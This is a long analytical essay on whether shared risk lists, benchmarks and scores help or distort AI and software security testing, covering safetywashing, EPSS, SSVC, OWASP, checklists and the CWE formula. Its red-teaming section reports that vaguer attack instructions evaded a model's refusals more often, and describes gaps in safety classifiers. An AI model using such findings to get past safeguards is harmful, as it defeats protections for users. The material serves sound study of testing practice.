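Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. But the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the first is right more often.

The gains are still real, since a model that repeats fewer popular misconceptions is more truthful, however its developer achieved it. Ren, Basart and colleagues worry that a company could advertise a larger model as safety research, and that researchers could spend their time on problems that larger models would solve anyway. Other risks grow with capability. On tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, more capable models were more dangerous, with correlations between capability and safety scores of −0.81 to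 −0.88.

Later researchers have found that the labels are unreliable. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models in different orders. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. One bias benchmark, BBQ, includes questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a release can appear to cover bias when its only bias score may mostly reflect reasoning.

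Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement between tests isn't always a fault, because a concept like bias may have several parts that don't vary together. Wang and colleagues say the same of tests of AI agents, which cover different behaviour. But a buyer who sees only the label "agent safety" could be badly misled. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B did best at not carrying out harmful tasks and worst at recognising harmless records as harmless.

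New categories can sometimes correct the distortions that existing ones cause. A model can do well on tests of refusal by refusing nearly everything, so researchers built separate tests for over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored high on one type of test tended to score low on the other. Of all the pairs of labels they examined, these two most clearly measured different things.

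The charge of safetywashing would not hold for any category in which safety scores rose while general capability stayed the same. *Safetywashing* itself identifies some possible examples, such as resistance to jailbreaks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict.

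### Whose harms get a category

The remaining objection predates language models. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied disease codes, the classification of nurses' work and apartheid South Africa's racial categories. They argue that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". For example, a school that sorts pupils by standardised tests rewards some kinds of knowledge and makes others invisible. They consider such choices unavoidable and call them "not bad, but dangerous".

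Adding the missing category may not solve the problem, because a category that recognises one group could weaken the statistics that others rely on. In 1997 the US government decided to let people choose more than one race in its official statistics. People who identified as multiracial marched on Washington over the question, while many African American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they expected it to blur distinctions that mattered for policy.

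In AI, the people who choose the categories are often those who build or regulate the product. Government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion had compiled the keyword list for the chatbot in the red-teaming interviews, so it covered what worried them. When Ren, Cheon and Li asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague answers. One said teenagers, and another said only the company's own customers. A product manager in school education said his team wanted to test for misleading material, though they usually called it "not good" rather than "harmful".

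The Knight First Amendment Institute essay objects that AI rules generally leave risk management to developers and the companies that use their models. It argues that these firms lack independence and represent few interests beyond those of their economic stakeholders. None of the company policies in the AIR study mentioned harm to workers, which fits that description.

Taxonomies based on public input also leave out risks, though different ones. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) presents a taxonomy drawn from Reddit posts and compares it with the MIT repository's. The Reddit taxonomy has categories for vendors' hype and for floods of unlabelled AI content, but nothing corresponding to MIT's category for the centralisation of power and unfair distribution of benefits, or to its category for the welfare of AI systems.

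No observation could refute the general claim that categories favour some points of view, because every list leaves something out. A narrower claim, that people who write lists tend to overlook harms to people unlike themselves, is testable. If developers, regulators, workers and users wrote lists separately and produced much the same categories, that would be evidence against it. The Reddit taxonomy provides some evidence of agreement, since it covers MIT's entries on security attacks, overreliance and pollution of the information ecosystem, but Reddit users are not representative of the people AI affects. The objection would also matter much less in practice if adding a category didn't change what companies test or spend money on.

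## The case that the effect depends on how a list is used

Another view is that supporters and critics of shared lists are both right, but about different uses. On this view, a list helps when people use it as a vocabulary, so that two companies call the same failure by the same name, or as a minimum set of tests, so that nobody releases a product without checking for the obvious problems. It does harm when people test only for what is on the list, or try to raise their scores instead of fixing the flaws.

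A red team attacking the office assistant could use the OWASP LLM Top 10 well or badly. It could test all ten categories by Wednesday and spend the rest of the week on anything that looked odd. Or its manager could count completed categories and end the exercise when the count reached ten. In the second case, the team would probably miss any failure outside the list, but mainly because of the manager's rule rather than the list itself.

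*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this position when it advises security teams to treat scores as "advisory inputs" to a decision that also considers the organisation's own circumstances. Some publishers have tried to build the same idea into their lists. OWASP, for instance, reserves two of the ten places on its web list for risks that practitioners choose in a survey. Three other designs change how a team decides what to fix first, and researchers have compared all of them with CVSS or with each other.

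### A catalogue of flaws that attackers already use

CISA's directive *BOD 22-01* created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in November 2021. Under the directive, a flaw qualifies only if there is reliable evidence that attackers are using it against real organisations. Federal agencies then had 14 days to fix recent flaws and six months to fix older ones, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), the security vendor Tenable's guide to the rules that have since replaced the directive. Entry doesn't depend on a severity score, so a vendor can't keep its product out of the catalogue by giving a flaw a lower score.

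The catalogue works well as a minimum list of flaws to fix, since a known attack is about the best reason to fix one. Fixing only the listed flaws would be dangerous, because a flaw can't be listed until attackers have used it, and CISA doesn't learn of every attack. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* that a flaw may also be left out because its vendor hasn't acknowledged it or has no patch. (Half of them work for Lockheed Martin, which has its own threat score.) NIST has proposed another metric, which estimates how likely attackers are to have already used a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"*.

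Many organisations don't fix even this minimum set of flaws, so a short and credible list evidently isn't enough by itself. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose to 43 days. CISA quoted these figures from the telecoms company Verizon when it changed its rules in June 2026 (CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*).

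### Predicting the next 30 days

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use each published security flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers collect facts about every flaw, such as its vendor, its age, the words in its description, whether attack code is public and whether sensors have recorded attacks. A machine-learning model learns from past cases which of these facts tend to accompany exploitation.

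Most of the probabilities are small, but they add up. If a flaw's 30-day probability is $p$ and stays constant, its probability over a year is

$$1-(1-p)^{365/30}.$$

A flaw with a 3% chance this month has a 31% chance over the year. Hellsten and colleagues used this conversion for power-grid equipment, which criminals seldom attack because they would make little money from it.

The developers' own comparison with CVSS strongly favours EPSS. In Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, a team that fixes every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would fix 50.7% of all published flaws and catch 74.6% of those that attackers used in the following month, but only about 6% of its repairs would be to flaws that attackers used. With the fourth version of EPSS, the team could catch about as many by fixing 6% of published flaws, and 47% of its repairs would be to flaws that attackers used. Empirical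 Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for the fifth version, released on 15 June 2026, and 0.514 for the fourth, on a measure where a perfect model scores 1 and a random guess about 0.025.

Old flaws probably account for part of this success. The model's inputs include recorded attacks, and attackers who used a flaw last month are likely to use it again next month. New flaws are harder to predict because they have no such history.

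Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a test of that kind in *Ties at the Top*. They took flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, reconstructed the EPSS and CVSS scores each one had 30 days after publication, and removed those already in CISA's catalogue, which left 38,368. Over the next 180 days, 40 of these entered the catalogue. The top 5% by EPSS score contained 16 of the 40, and the top 5% by CVSS score contained 5. A random 5% would contain 2 on average.

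CVSS did badly partly because it can't separate many of the highest-scoring flaws. In this test 3,743 flaws shared a score of 9.8, so a tie-breaking rule that favoured earlier publication filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised CVSS only to nine. In a second test, on flaws published in the first three months of 2026, CVSS caught four of 11 and EPSS caught three. Different tie-breaking could have given CVSS anything from one to five, so this result is weak evidence about which is better. Both tests used the fourth version of EPSS.

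EPSS looks like the better ranking on this evidence, but a team that fixed only the flaws on the EPSS list would still miss many flaws. In the 2025 test, 21 of the 40 flaws that entered the catalogue later were on neither list. Another 92 had entered by day 30, 70 of them by day 7, which leaves little time for any prediction. The team would also have to fix about 120 flaws from the EPSS list for each one that later entered the catalogue.

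Outsiders can't fully inspect the model either. A member of the EPSS interest group called the process "opaque" and warned that the free scores could disappear if a few key people decided to stop producing them or start charging. The member was writing for CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University that maintains a competing system, SSVC.

### Four questions and a deadline

In SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to an action instead of calculating a score. In the version that CISA published in 2022, the questions are whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, whether they would gain partial or total control, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being. The four outcomes range from "Track",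 which means fixing the flaw on the usual schedule, through "Track*" and "Attend" to "Act", which means fixing it as soon as possible.

CISA (2026) drew on SSVC for a new binding directive, BOD 26-04, in June 2026. The directive replaced the flat deadlines for the KEV catalogue and the 2019 rule that tied deadlines to CVSS severity. Agencies now answer four yes-or-no questions, and each of the 16 combinations of answers leads to one of five deadlines. The table shows some of these combinations, as Tenable describes them.

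| Reachable from the internet? | In the KEV catalogue? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Yes | Either | Total | 3 days, and a check for signs of intrusion |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade |

CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every flaw. An agency has to work out only whether its own machine is reachable from the internet. This is close to what the conditional position recommends, because everyone shares the same facts about the flaw and two agencies can still reach different deadlines for it. An agency can also earn a longer deadline by taking the machine off the public internet. That is one way to improve the result, but unlike training a model on its test, it makes an attack harder.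 (The agency could also mislabel the machine, which wouldn't.)

CISA found that 1% of flaws at one large agency fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than this finding suggests. CyberScoop quotes him as "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply, so it is too early to know whether the directive gets the right flaws fixed.

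### What happens to a team that switches

Koscinski and colleagues compared four systems on the same 600 flaws, which Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024: CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, a research score that a neural network produces from a flaw's description. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. When the researchers sorted the scores into bands, agreement between pairs of systems was no better than chance, with kappas between −0.01 and 0.03.

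The kappas exaggerate the disagreement. EPSS gives most flaws a tiny probability, whereas most CVSS scores are in the upper half of the scale, so the two would put flaws in different bands even if they ranked all 600 in the same order. Rank correlations avoid this problem, and those between CVSS and EPSS were weak to moderate, so the disagreement is still large enough to matter to a team choosing between them.

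More than half of the 600 flaws were in the top three occupied bands for CVSS, compared with four for EPSS. A team that switched from CVSS to EPSS and kept fixing every flaw in the top three bands would go from over 300 urgent repairs to four.

An EPSS cutoff of 0.1 would also miss nearly all the flaws that mattered most. Thirteen of the 600 were in the KEV catalogue. Twelve of those 13 had CVSS scores of at least 7, but only one had an EPSS probability above 0.1, and three had no EPSS score. This is only weak evidence for CVSS, since it rates more than half of all flaws as high and so would catch most of any group.

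The researchers then found that only 19.9% of all 1,226 flaws in the catalogue had reached an EPSS probability of 0.5 before being listed. Another 22.4% had no score before then. Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor. But 0.5 is a very high threshold for a team that only wants to know what to fix first. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's test, CVE-2025-68613, had a probability of 0.035 a week after publication, which already put it in the top 5%. The probability had risen to 0.638 by day 30, and CISA listed the flaw in March 2026. Koscinski and colleagues' data also end in 2024, before the fourth and fifth versions of EPSS.

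SSVC's results depend heavily on who is using it. It put all 13 exploited flaws in the top class for an organisation whose systems are vital, but put five of them in the lowest class for one with little at stake. The researchers had entered the catalogue listing as an input, so SSVC didn't predict these attacks. Hellsten and colleagues applied it to 659 records from a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015, and it put 621 in the lowest class, "Track". SSVC is meant to give different users different answers, but a team with 621 flaws marked "Track" still needs another way to sort them.

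A team that simply switches systems is therefore likely to replace one set of mistakes with another. CVSS measures how bad a flaw could be, which experts often disagree about, and EPSS estimates how likely an attack is. Someone who reads an EPSS probability of 0.035 as a low severity score will make the wrong decision even if the probability is accurate. Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining the systems into a weighted score, though they haven't validated the weights. Koscinski and colleagues think averaging would only add confusion, and would rather each team interpret the separate scores based on what its own machines do.

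### The EU code's search for unnamed risks

The EU code of practice applies the same idea to AI. It names four systemic risks as a minimum, and signatories must also list other risks a model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In doing so, they must consider what they know about the model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which are systemic.

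On paper, this keeps developers from considering only the four named risks. But the developer both conducts the search and judges what it finds, and each additional systemic risk means more testing and perhaps a delayed release. A company could complete every step and conclude there was nothing to add. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the search was serious, because the full report on a model goes to the EU's AI Office and the code requires a public summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Good evidence that the search works would be a report in which a developer added a fifth risk, tested for it, and changed the model or its release as a result.

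A named risk can still be defined in different ways. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research compared definitions of loss of control, one of the four. The code's definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent, while the *International AI Safety Report* defines it as having no clear path back to control. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees: deviations that are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" losses that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost, and "strict" losses that are permanent, such as human extinction. A developer could report that it had assessed loss of control after testing for only one of these degrees.

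### What the position predicts

An obvious complaint about "it depends on use" is that it can never be wrong. If a list does harm, its defenders can say that people misused it, and if it helps, that they used it properly. To be worth anything, the position has to predict which uses will fail before the results are in. It seems to commit its supporters to at least these predictions:

1. Suppose two equally skilled red teams get the same list, and their managers judge one by categories covered and the other by failures found anywhere. The second should find more unlisted failures and about as many listed ones. If it finds no more than the first, the way managers use the list matters less than the position implies.
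2. Where a score triggers a deadline, and the organisation that must meet the deadline also chooses the score, scores should bunch just below the threshold. There should be no such bunching where nothing depends on the score.
3. Flaws that agencies defer under BOD 26-04 should rarely turn out to be ones that attackers use. At the agency CISA examined, 60% of flaws could wait, so if attackers picked at random, about 60% of the flaws they used would come from that group. The true share should be far lower. Anyone checking this must use the deadline a flaw had before the first known attack, since entering the catalogue shortens it.
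4. Training a model on a single test for a category should improve its results on that test more than on withheld tests of the same failure, and training on several tests should narrow the difference. Anthropic's two experiments already fit this prediction.
5. An open-ended search should add risks mainly where someone independent checks it. If developers' reports under the EU code cover only the four named risks for years, while serious incidents of other kinds keep occurring, then the minimum has become a boundary.

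A harder problem for the position is that the publisher of a list often can't control how others use it. CISA's catalogue was binding only on federal agencies, but according to Tenable, organisations around the world adopted it as a guide to what to fix first. A buyer or regulator may later turn a list intended as vocabulary into a pass mark. If that happens to nearly every list with scores attached, the effect will still depend on use, but the critics will have been right about what to expect.

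## Whether a category list changes what testers find

Critics of shared lists predict that testers who work from one will overlook failures that aren't on it. The interviews with red teamers suggest that this happens, but they can't show what the same people would have found without a list. OWASP came closer to that comparison, more or less by accident, when it changed how it asked companies for data.

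### OWASP's request for data

OWASP compiles its Top 10 for web applications largely from test results that security companies contribute. For the 2017 edition, it asked them about a fixed set of CWE types and provided a field for anything else they had found. OWASP says the set had about 30 types, but Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, says 35 in Contrast Security's *Behind-the-Scenes Observations on the 2021 OWASP Top Ten* (2021).

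Contributors hardly used the extra field. In *A00:2021*, its introduction to the next edition, OWASP wrote that organisations "would primarily focus on just those 30 CWEs" and seldom reported others they had found. For 2021 it therefore dropped the fixed set, asked for results on any CWE, and received data on almost 400. It made the same open request for 2025 and received data on 589, according to OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks*.

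Some of this increase would have happened anyway. The 2021 data covered more than 500,000 applications, up from 114,000, and a larger sample turns up more of the rare flaws. Testing tools had also improved, and CWE had gained entries. The number of contributors doesn't explain the increase, since OWASP (2017) used 23 data sets for the earlier edition and Glas counts only 13 contributing organisations in 2021.

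OWASP's request stayed the same from 2021 to 2025, so those years give a rough idea of how much these other causes matter. The number of applications rose more than fivefold, to 2.8 million, and the number of types in the data rose by almost half. If the number of types that contributors could report had also grown by half between 2017 and 2021, they could have reported about 270 in 2017, when OWASP's form collected about 30. This estimate is crude, but it would have to be about nine times the true number for the form to have made no difference.

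The form mainly affected reporting, though. OWASP says contributors had seen other weaknesses but didn't write them down. A company that volunteers its data has little reason to fill in an optional field, so saving effort explains the omissions at least as well as narrowed attention does. The omissions are good evidence that a list limits what people report, but much weaker evidence that it limits what they find. They still affected the published ranking. Glas thinks a broader data set would probably have brought more kinds of vulnerability into the 2017 categories.

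An open request also limits what people can report if they have to answer in CWE types. OWASP complained in 2017 that some of the most important emerging weaknesses had no CWE entry. A contributor who found such a weakness would have had to omit it or file it under the nearest type.

### The delay before a weakness appears in the data

Even unrestricted data lags behind new weaknesses, because someone has to discover a weakness and work out how to test for it, toolmakers have to automate the test, and companies have to run it on thousands of applications. OWASP estimates that it probably takes years before the industry can test for a weakness reliably at scale.

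Some weaknesses may be missed because testing for them is hard to automate. To find out whether a company keeps adequate security logs, for example, a tester has to attack its systems and then ask whether anyone noticed.

Cross-site request forgery is an extreme case of the delay. In this attack, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a command, such as a bank transfer, to another site where the visitor is logged in. Andrew van der Stock, who led the 2017 edition, recalls that he put it on the 2007 list without any data, although practically every application had the flaw. A list based only on test data would have omitted it. By 2017 fewer than 5% of applications had it, and OWASP dropped the category. Van der Stock counts this as a success for the list. Modern programming frameworks now prevent the attack automatically, but it is hard to say how far the list prompted their makers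 to add this protection.

To compensate, OWASP fills only eight of the ten places from the data and leaves two to a survey of practitioners. In 2017 more than 500 responses led it to add insecure deserialization, in which a program rebuilds an object from data an attacker may have altered, and insufficient logging. Nearly 450 people answered the next survey. Their first choice was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch addresses the attacker can't reach directly. OWASP added it to the 2021 list even though the test data alone didn't justify a place. Their second choice had already qualified on the data, so the other place went to their third, which was again insufficient logging.

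At first the survey had the same weakness as the data request. The 2017 version let practitioners choose from only 25 CWE types, and OWASP promised more choices in the next version.

### Checklists in code review

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a list helps people find flaws. They asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users on a website. The researchers had planted two flaws in it. When a database command failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

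The researchers randomly assigned the developers to four groups. The first simply reviewed the code. The second was told to look for security problems and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The third and fourth got the same instruction plus a checklist, and had to work through every item. For the longer checklist, the researchers chose 22 of OWASP's 78 items, some of which didn't apply to this code. The shorter one had seven items, all relevant. Both lists covered the two planted flaws.

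| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with tailored 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The paper's abstract gives the effect of the instruction as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With two flaws each to find, the 41 reviewers who had only the instruction found 44 out of a possible 82, and the 33 without it found 8 out of 66. The ratio of the odds is

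$$\frac{44/38}{8/58} \approx 8.4,$$

while the ratio of the probabilities is

$$\frac{44/82}{8/66} \approx 4.4.$$

A fourfold increase is still remarkable for a change that takes so little effort. The size of the increase for each flaw is less certain, especially for the logged password, which only one person in the ordinary group found.

The most likely explanation is attention. Several reviewers in the ordinary group said they missed a flaw because they were concentrating on something other than security, such as the structure of the code. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (Braz and Bacchelli, 2022) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 182 practitioners. Nine mentioned security when asked which issues they focus on in a review, but after the survey brought up the subject, 111 said they always consider it.

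Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference beyond the instruction, but the groups were small, so a useful effect is still possible. After adjustment for experience and other factors, the tailored checklist multiplied the odds of finding MD5 by about 1.3, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the paper's regression runs from about 0.4 to 4.

Reviewers' comments suggest why the checklist items didn't help more. One reviewer with a checklist still judged MD5 a good choice because he didn't know it was weak. A reminder to check the algorithm only helps someone who knows the answer or looks it up, and at least one reviewer did look it up. Of the 76 people with checklists, 32 found them helpful, and a few read theirs only after finishing the review. Earlier research that Braz and colleagues discuss is also mixed. In one experiment, students with a checklist found more defects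 and raised fewer false alarms, while other researchers found no difference.

The experiment could not test the claim, made by critics of risk taxonomies, that checklists narrow people's search. Both planted flaws were on both checklists, and the researchers had removed other problems from the code, so reviewers had no unlisted flaws to miss.

The study also had no group that received a checklist without the instruction. In many companies, reviewers learn from a security checklist that they should think about security at all, so a checklist alone might have most of the effect that the instruction had here. A long list could also be more useful for a large system, where nobody can keep every risk in mind, than for 160 lines of code.

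If the result carries over to AI, a list should help most when it includes a concern that testers hadn't considered, and much less when it subdivides a familiar one. For example, a red team that has only tested for offensive language might learn a lot from seeing "prompt injection" on a list, while a team that already tests for it would probably gain less from a list of its subtypes.

### Red teaming with different instructions

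An equivalent experiment on a language model would be fairly simple. Researchers would plant a dozen failures in a system, write a list that named half of them, and give the list to one of two equally skilled red teams. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest work compares different instructions, or compares exercises that differed in many other ways.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a language model as the attacker so they could vary only the instructions. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name a harm more or less precisely. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that domain, the middle version specified loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making a particular poison. Five exercises, three domains and three levels of detail gave 45 sets of instructions. The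 attacker produced 100 prompts from each set for each of five target models, and another model judged whether the targets' answers gave usable help with something harmful.

Narrower instructions were often less successful:

| Harm named | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

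On one well-guarded model, GLM-5.2, the attack success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with either of the more specific ones. Feffer and his co-authors think that naming a notorious danger triggered the model's refusals, while vaguer attacks got through. The interviews with red teamers also suggested that developers defend the best-known risks first.

Instructions that defined harm explicitly also did worse than those that didn't, at 15.1% against 18.7%. Instructions with worked examples did better than those without, at 21.7% against 14.4%. Most taxonomies consist mainly of definitions, so this might be a reason to add examples. But whether instructions had definitions or examples depended on which of the five exercises they came from, and other differences between those exercises could explain the results.

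Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise's coverage of risks is largely a design decision, which is a broader claim than their data support. They measured how often attacks succeeded, but an attacker could succeed more often while finding fewer kinds of failure. Every set of instructions also named a domain, so no attacker worked without a category. The patterns recurred when a frontier model replaced the attacker or target, but human testers might react differently to the same wording.

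The best evidence on human testers comes from *STAR* (2024), in which Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues argue that testers who are free to try anything drift towards familiar attacks and leave large areas untested. They therefore gave each of 225 red teamers randomly generated assignments, such as getting a model to produce hateful stereotypes about a particular group.

The researchers then compared samples of several thousand conversations each from their own exercise, Anthropic's earlier open-ended one, an exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, and conversations that real users had flagged as bad. They sorted all the conversations by topic into 20 clusters. Testers mostly produced what they had been told to look for. The cluster on gender and race bias held 25% of the assigned conversations and 4% of Anthropic's.

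Whether the assignments spread the testing more evenly is less clear. Weidinger and colleagues see less clustering on their map of the conversations, but by their counts the three largest clusters held 56% of the assigned conversations and 52% of Anthropic's. The assigned share is high partly because they deliberately concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes.

Two clusters, one on advice and recommendations and the other on software and image analysis, held 44% of the conversations that users flagged but no more than 1.3% of those from any of the three exercises. The comparison is loose because the exercises used different models and users flag useless answers as well as dangerous ones. But it casts doubt on the assumption that testers without a list would search everywhere. Anthropic's testers were free to choose their own attacks, and they also largely missed the subjects that users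 complained about most.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against treating a red team's failure to find a risk as evidence that the risk is low. It notes that the team's instructions, its members and the tools the model has can all influence which risks the team covers.

### Classifiers that meet an unfamiliar category

Many language model systems have a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Developers train it on examples, often sorted into categories. If those categories leave out a risk, the classifier may fail to flag requests that involve it. This effect is much easier to test in classifiers than in people, because researchers can remove a category from the training data and see what the classifier misses.

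In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this with four randomly chosen topics. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Topic | Trained on the topic | Topic removed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and other illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
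| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Three of the four barely changed, so the classifier had evidently learned something about harmful requests in general. The misinformation result is weaker evidence of this, because the researchers left a second misinformation category, about causing material harm with false claims, in the training data. The classifier had therefore seen examples closely related to the supposedly unseen topic.

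If the researchers scored each topic only on its unsafe prompts, the drop for copyright is larger than the scores suggest. The data set gives topics only to unsafe prompts, so precision would automatically be perfect and the scores would depend only on recall. In that case, the classifier went from catching about 77% of the copyright requests to about 45%. A request for the full text of a novel has little in common with a request for help with fraud or violence, which is probably why training on other harms didn't prepare the classifier for it. The result comes from one small model and four topics, but it suggests that omitting a risk from the categories does the most damage when that risk looks harmless.

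A test of a classifier for AI agents that operate computers showed a similar pattern. *HazardAuditor* (2026) reports the classifier's results on 6,400 requests, half of them unsafe, from a data set with a different taxonomy. It caught 96.5% of the requests involving malicious code and 95.1% of those for dangerous operations, but only 69.2% of those involving sensitive information and 43.0% of those involving resource abuse. Overall, it missed 596 unsafe requests and wrongly rejected 108 safe ones. Some categories may be harder than others, so the taxonomy may not explain the whole difference. An operator who had seen only the overall accuracy of 88.9% would not have known about the weak result on resource abuse.

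A model can also recognise that something is unsafe and still put it in the wrong category. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave models a list of risk categories with half the entries removed, then asked whether unsafe content fitted any of the remaining categories. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, tended to force the content into one of them. Across seven test datasets, F1 scores for recognising that a category was missing ranged from 15 to 43 for Gemini and from 32 to 57 for GPT-4o-mini.

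The researchers' own model scored between 57 and 68 after training on deliberately incomplete lists. Its lead is expected because they had trained it on the task they tested, but the improvement suggests that developers can at least partly train models not to put unlisted risks into familiar categories. A wrong label does little harm in a filter that only has to block unsafe content. It matters more when a company uses the labels to decide what to work on next. OWASP's contributors left unlisted weaknesses out of their reports, whereas these models labelled unlisted risks as familiar ones, which would inflate the counts for known problems and hide the new ones.

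## How counting rules and votes decide which risks rank highest

Even if every flaw has the right label, the publisher still has to turn the labels into a ranking. That means deciding whether common flaws should outrank severe ones, whether to count subtypes toward their broader category, and what to do when experts disagree with the records. These decisions can move a risk several places, or off the list, even if the flaws stay the same.

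### The formula behind the CWE Top 25

Every year MITRE publishes the CWE Top 25, a ranking of the weaknesses it considers most dangerous, and recommends it as a guide to investment and policy. MITRE counts the CVE records for each type of weakness and averages their CVSS scores. It then rescales both numbers and multiplies them. For a type $i$ with $N_i$ records and an average CVSS score of $\bar{S}_i$, the score in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* is

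$$\text{Score}_i = 100 \times \frac{N_i - N_{\min}}{N_{\max} - N_{\min}} \times \frac{\bar{S}_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

$N_{\min}$ and $N_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest numbers of records for any type, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest CVSS scores in the data. The first fraction is 1 for the most common type and 0 for the rarest. MITRE's view is that the list should exclude mistakes developers rarely make, however severe the results, and common mistakes that do little damage.

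The worked example in the table uses 2019 figures from *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020). Cross-site scripting had 1,571 records, more than any other type, with an average CVSS score of 5.83. SQL injection had 397 records, but its average score was 8.89. The table is based on two simplifying assumptions, that the rarest type had one record and that CVSS scores ran from 0 to 10.

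| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS score | Rescaled frequency | Rescaled severity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1,571 | 5.83 | 1.00 | 0.583 | 58.3 |
| SQL injection | 397 | 8.89 | 0.25 | 0.889 | 22.4 |

Cross-site scripting ranks well above SQL injection, which would have reached only 25.2 even if every SQL injection flaw had a CVSS score of 10. The assumed range of CVSS scores makes little difference to the order, because the two types would tie only if the lowest score in the data were about 4.8, and many flaws score lower than that.

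Galhardo and colleagues, most of whom worked at NIST, found the same pattern across the whole ranking. They applied the formula to 17,308 vulnerabilities from 2019, which fell into 124 types, and drew up top lists of every possible length. They compared each list with one that ranked the types by frequency alone. The two lists never differed by more than three entries, and at a length of 20 they contained the same types. Only one of the ten most severe types made that top 20. The final scores correlated at 0.98 with frequency and 0.18 with severity.

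When MITRE multiplies rescaled frequency by rescaled severity, frequency largely determines the order because it varies more. A few types account for a large share of the records and most types have very few, so rescaled frequency runs from almost nothing to 1. Rescaled severity ran only from 0.28 to 0.97.

MITRE used the same formula in 2025. Galhardo and colleagues' figures are for 2019, but the newer method does nothing to even out the frequencies, so frequency probably still determines nearly all of the ranking. MITRE also counts only records with a CVSS 3.0 or 3.1 score, because other versions calculate the score differently, so vulnerabilities with only a version 4 score don't affect the ranking.

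### Giving severity more influence

Galhardo and colleagues proposed a correction. They take the logarithm of each count twice, which compresses the differences between common and rare types. For any type with at least three records, the new frequency term is

$$F_i = \frac{\ln(\ln N_i)}{\ln(\ln N_{\max})}.$$

For SQL injection, this gives 0.90 instead of 0.25. The correction also rescales severity between the lowest and highest averages, so that it uses the full range from 0 to 1. On the same data, the corrected scores correlated at 0.86 with frequency and 0.66 with severity. In the resulting list of specific weaknesses for 2019, SQL injection came first and cross-site scripting didn't make the top 20.

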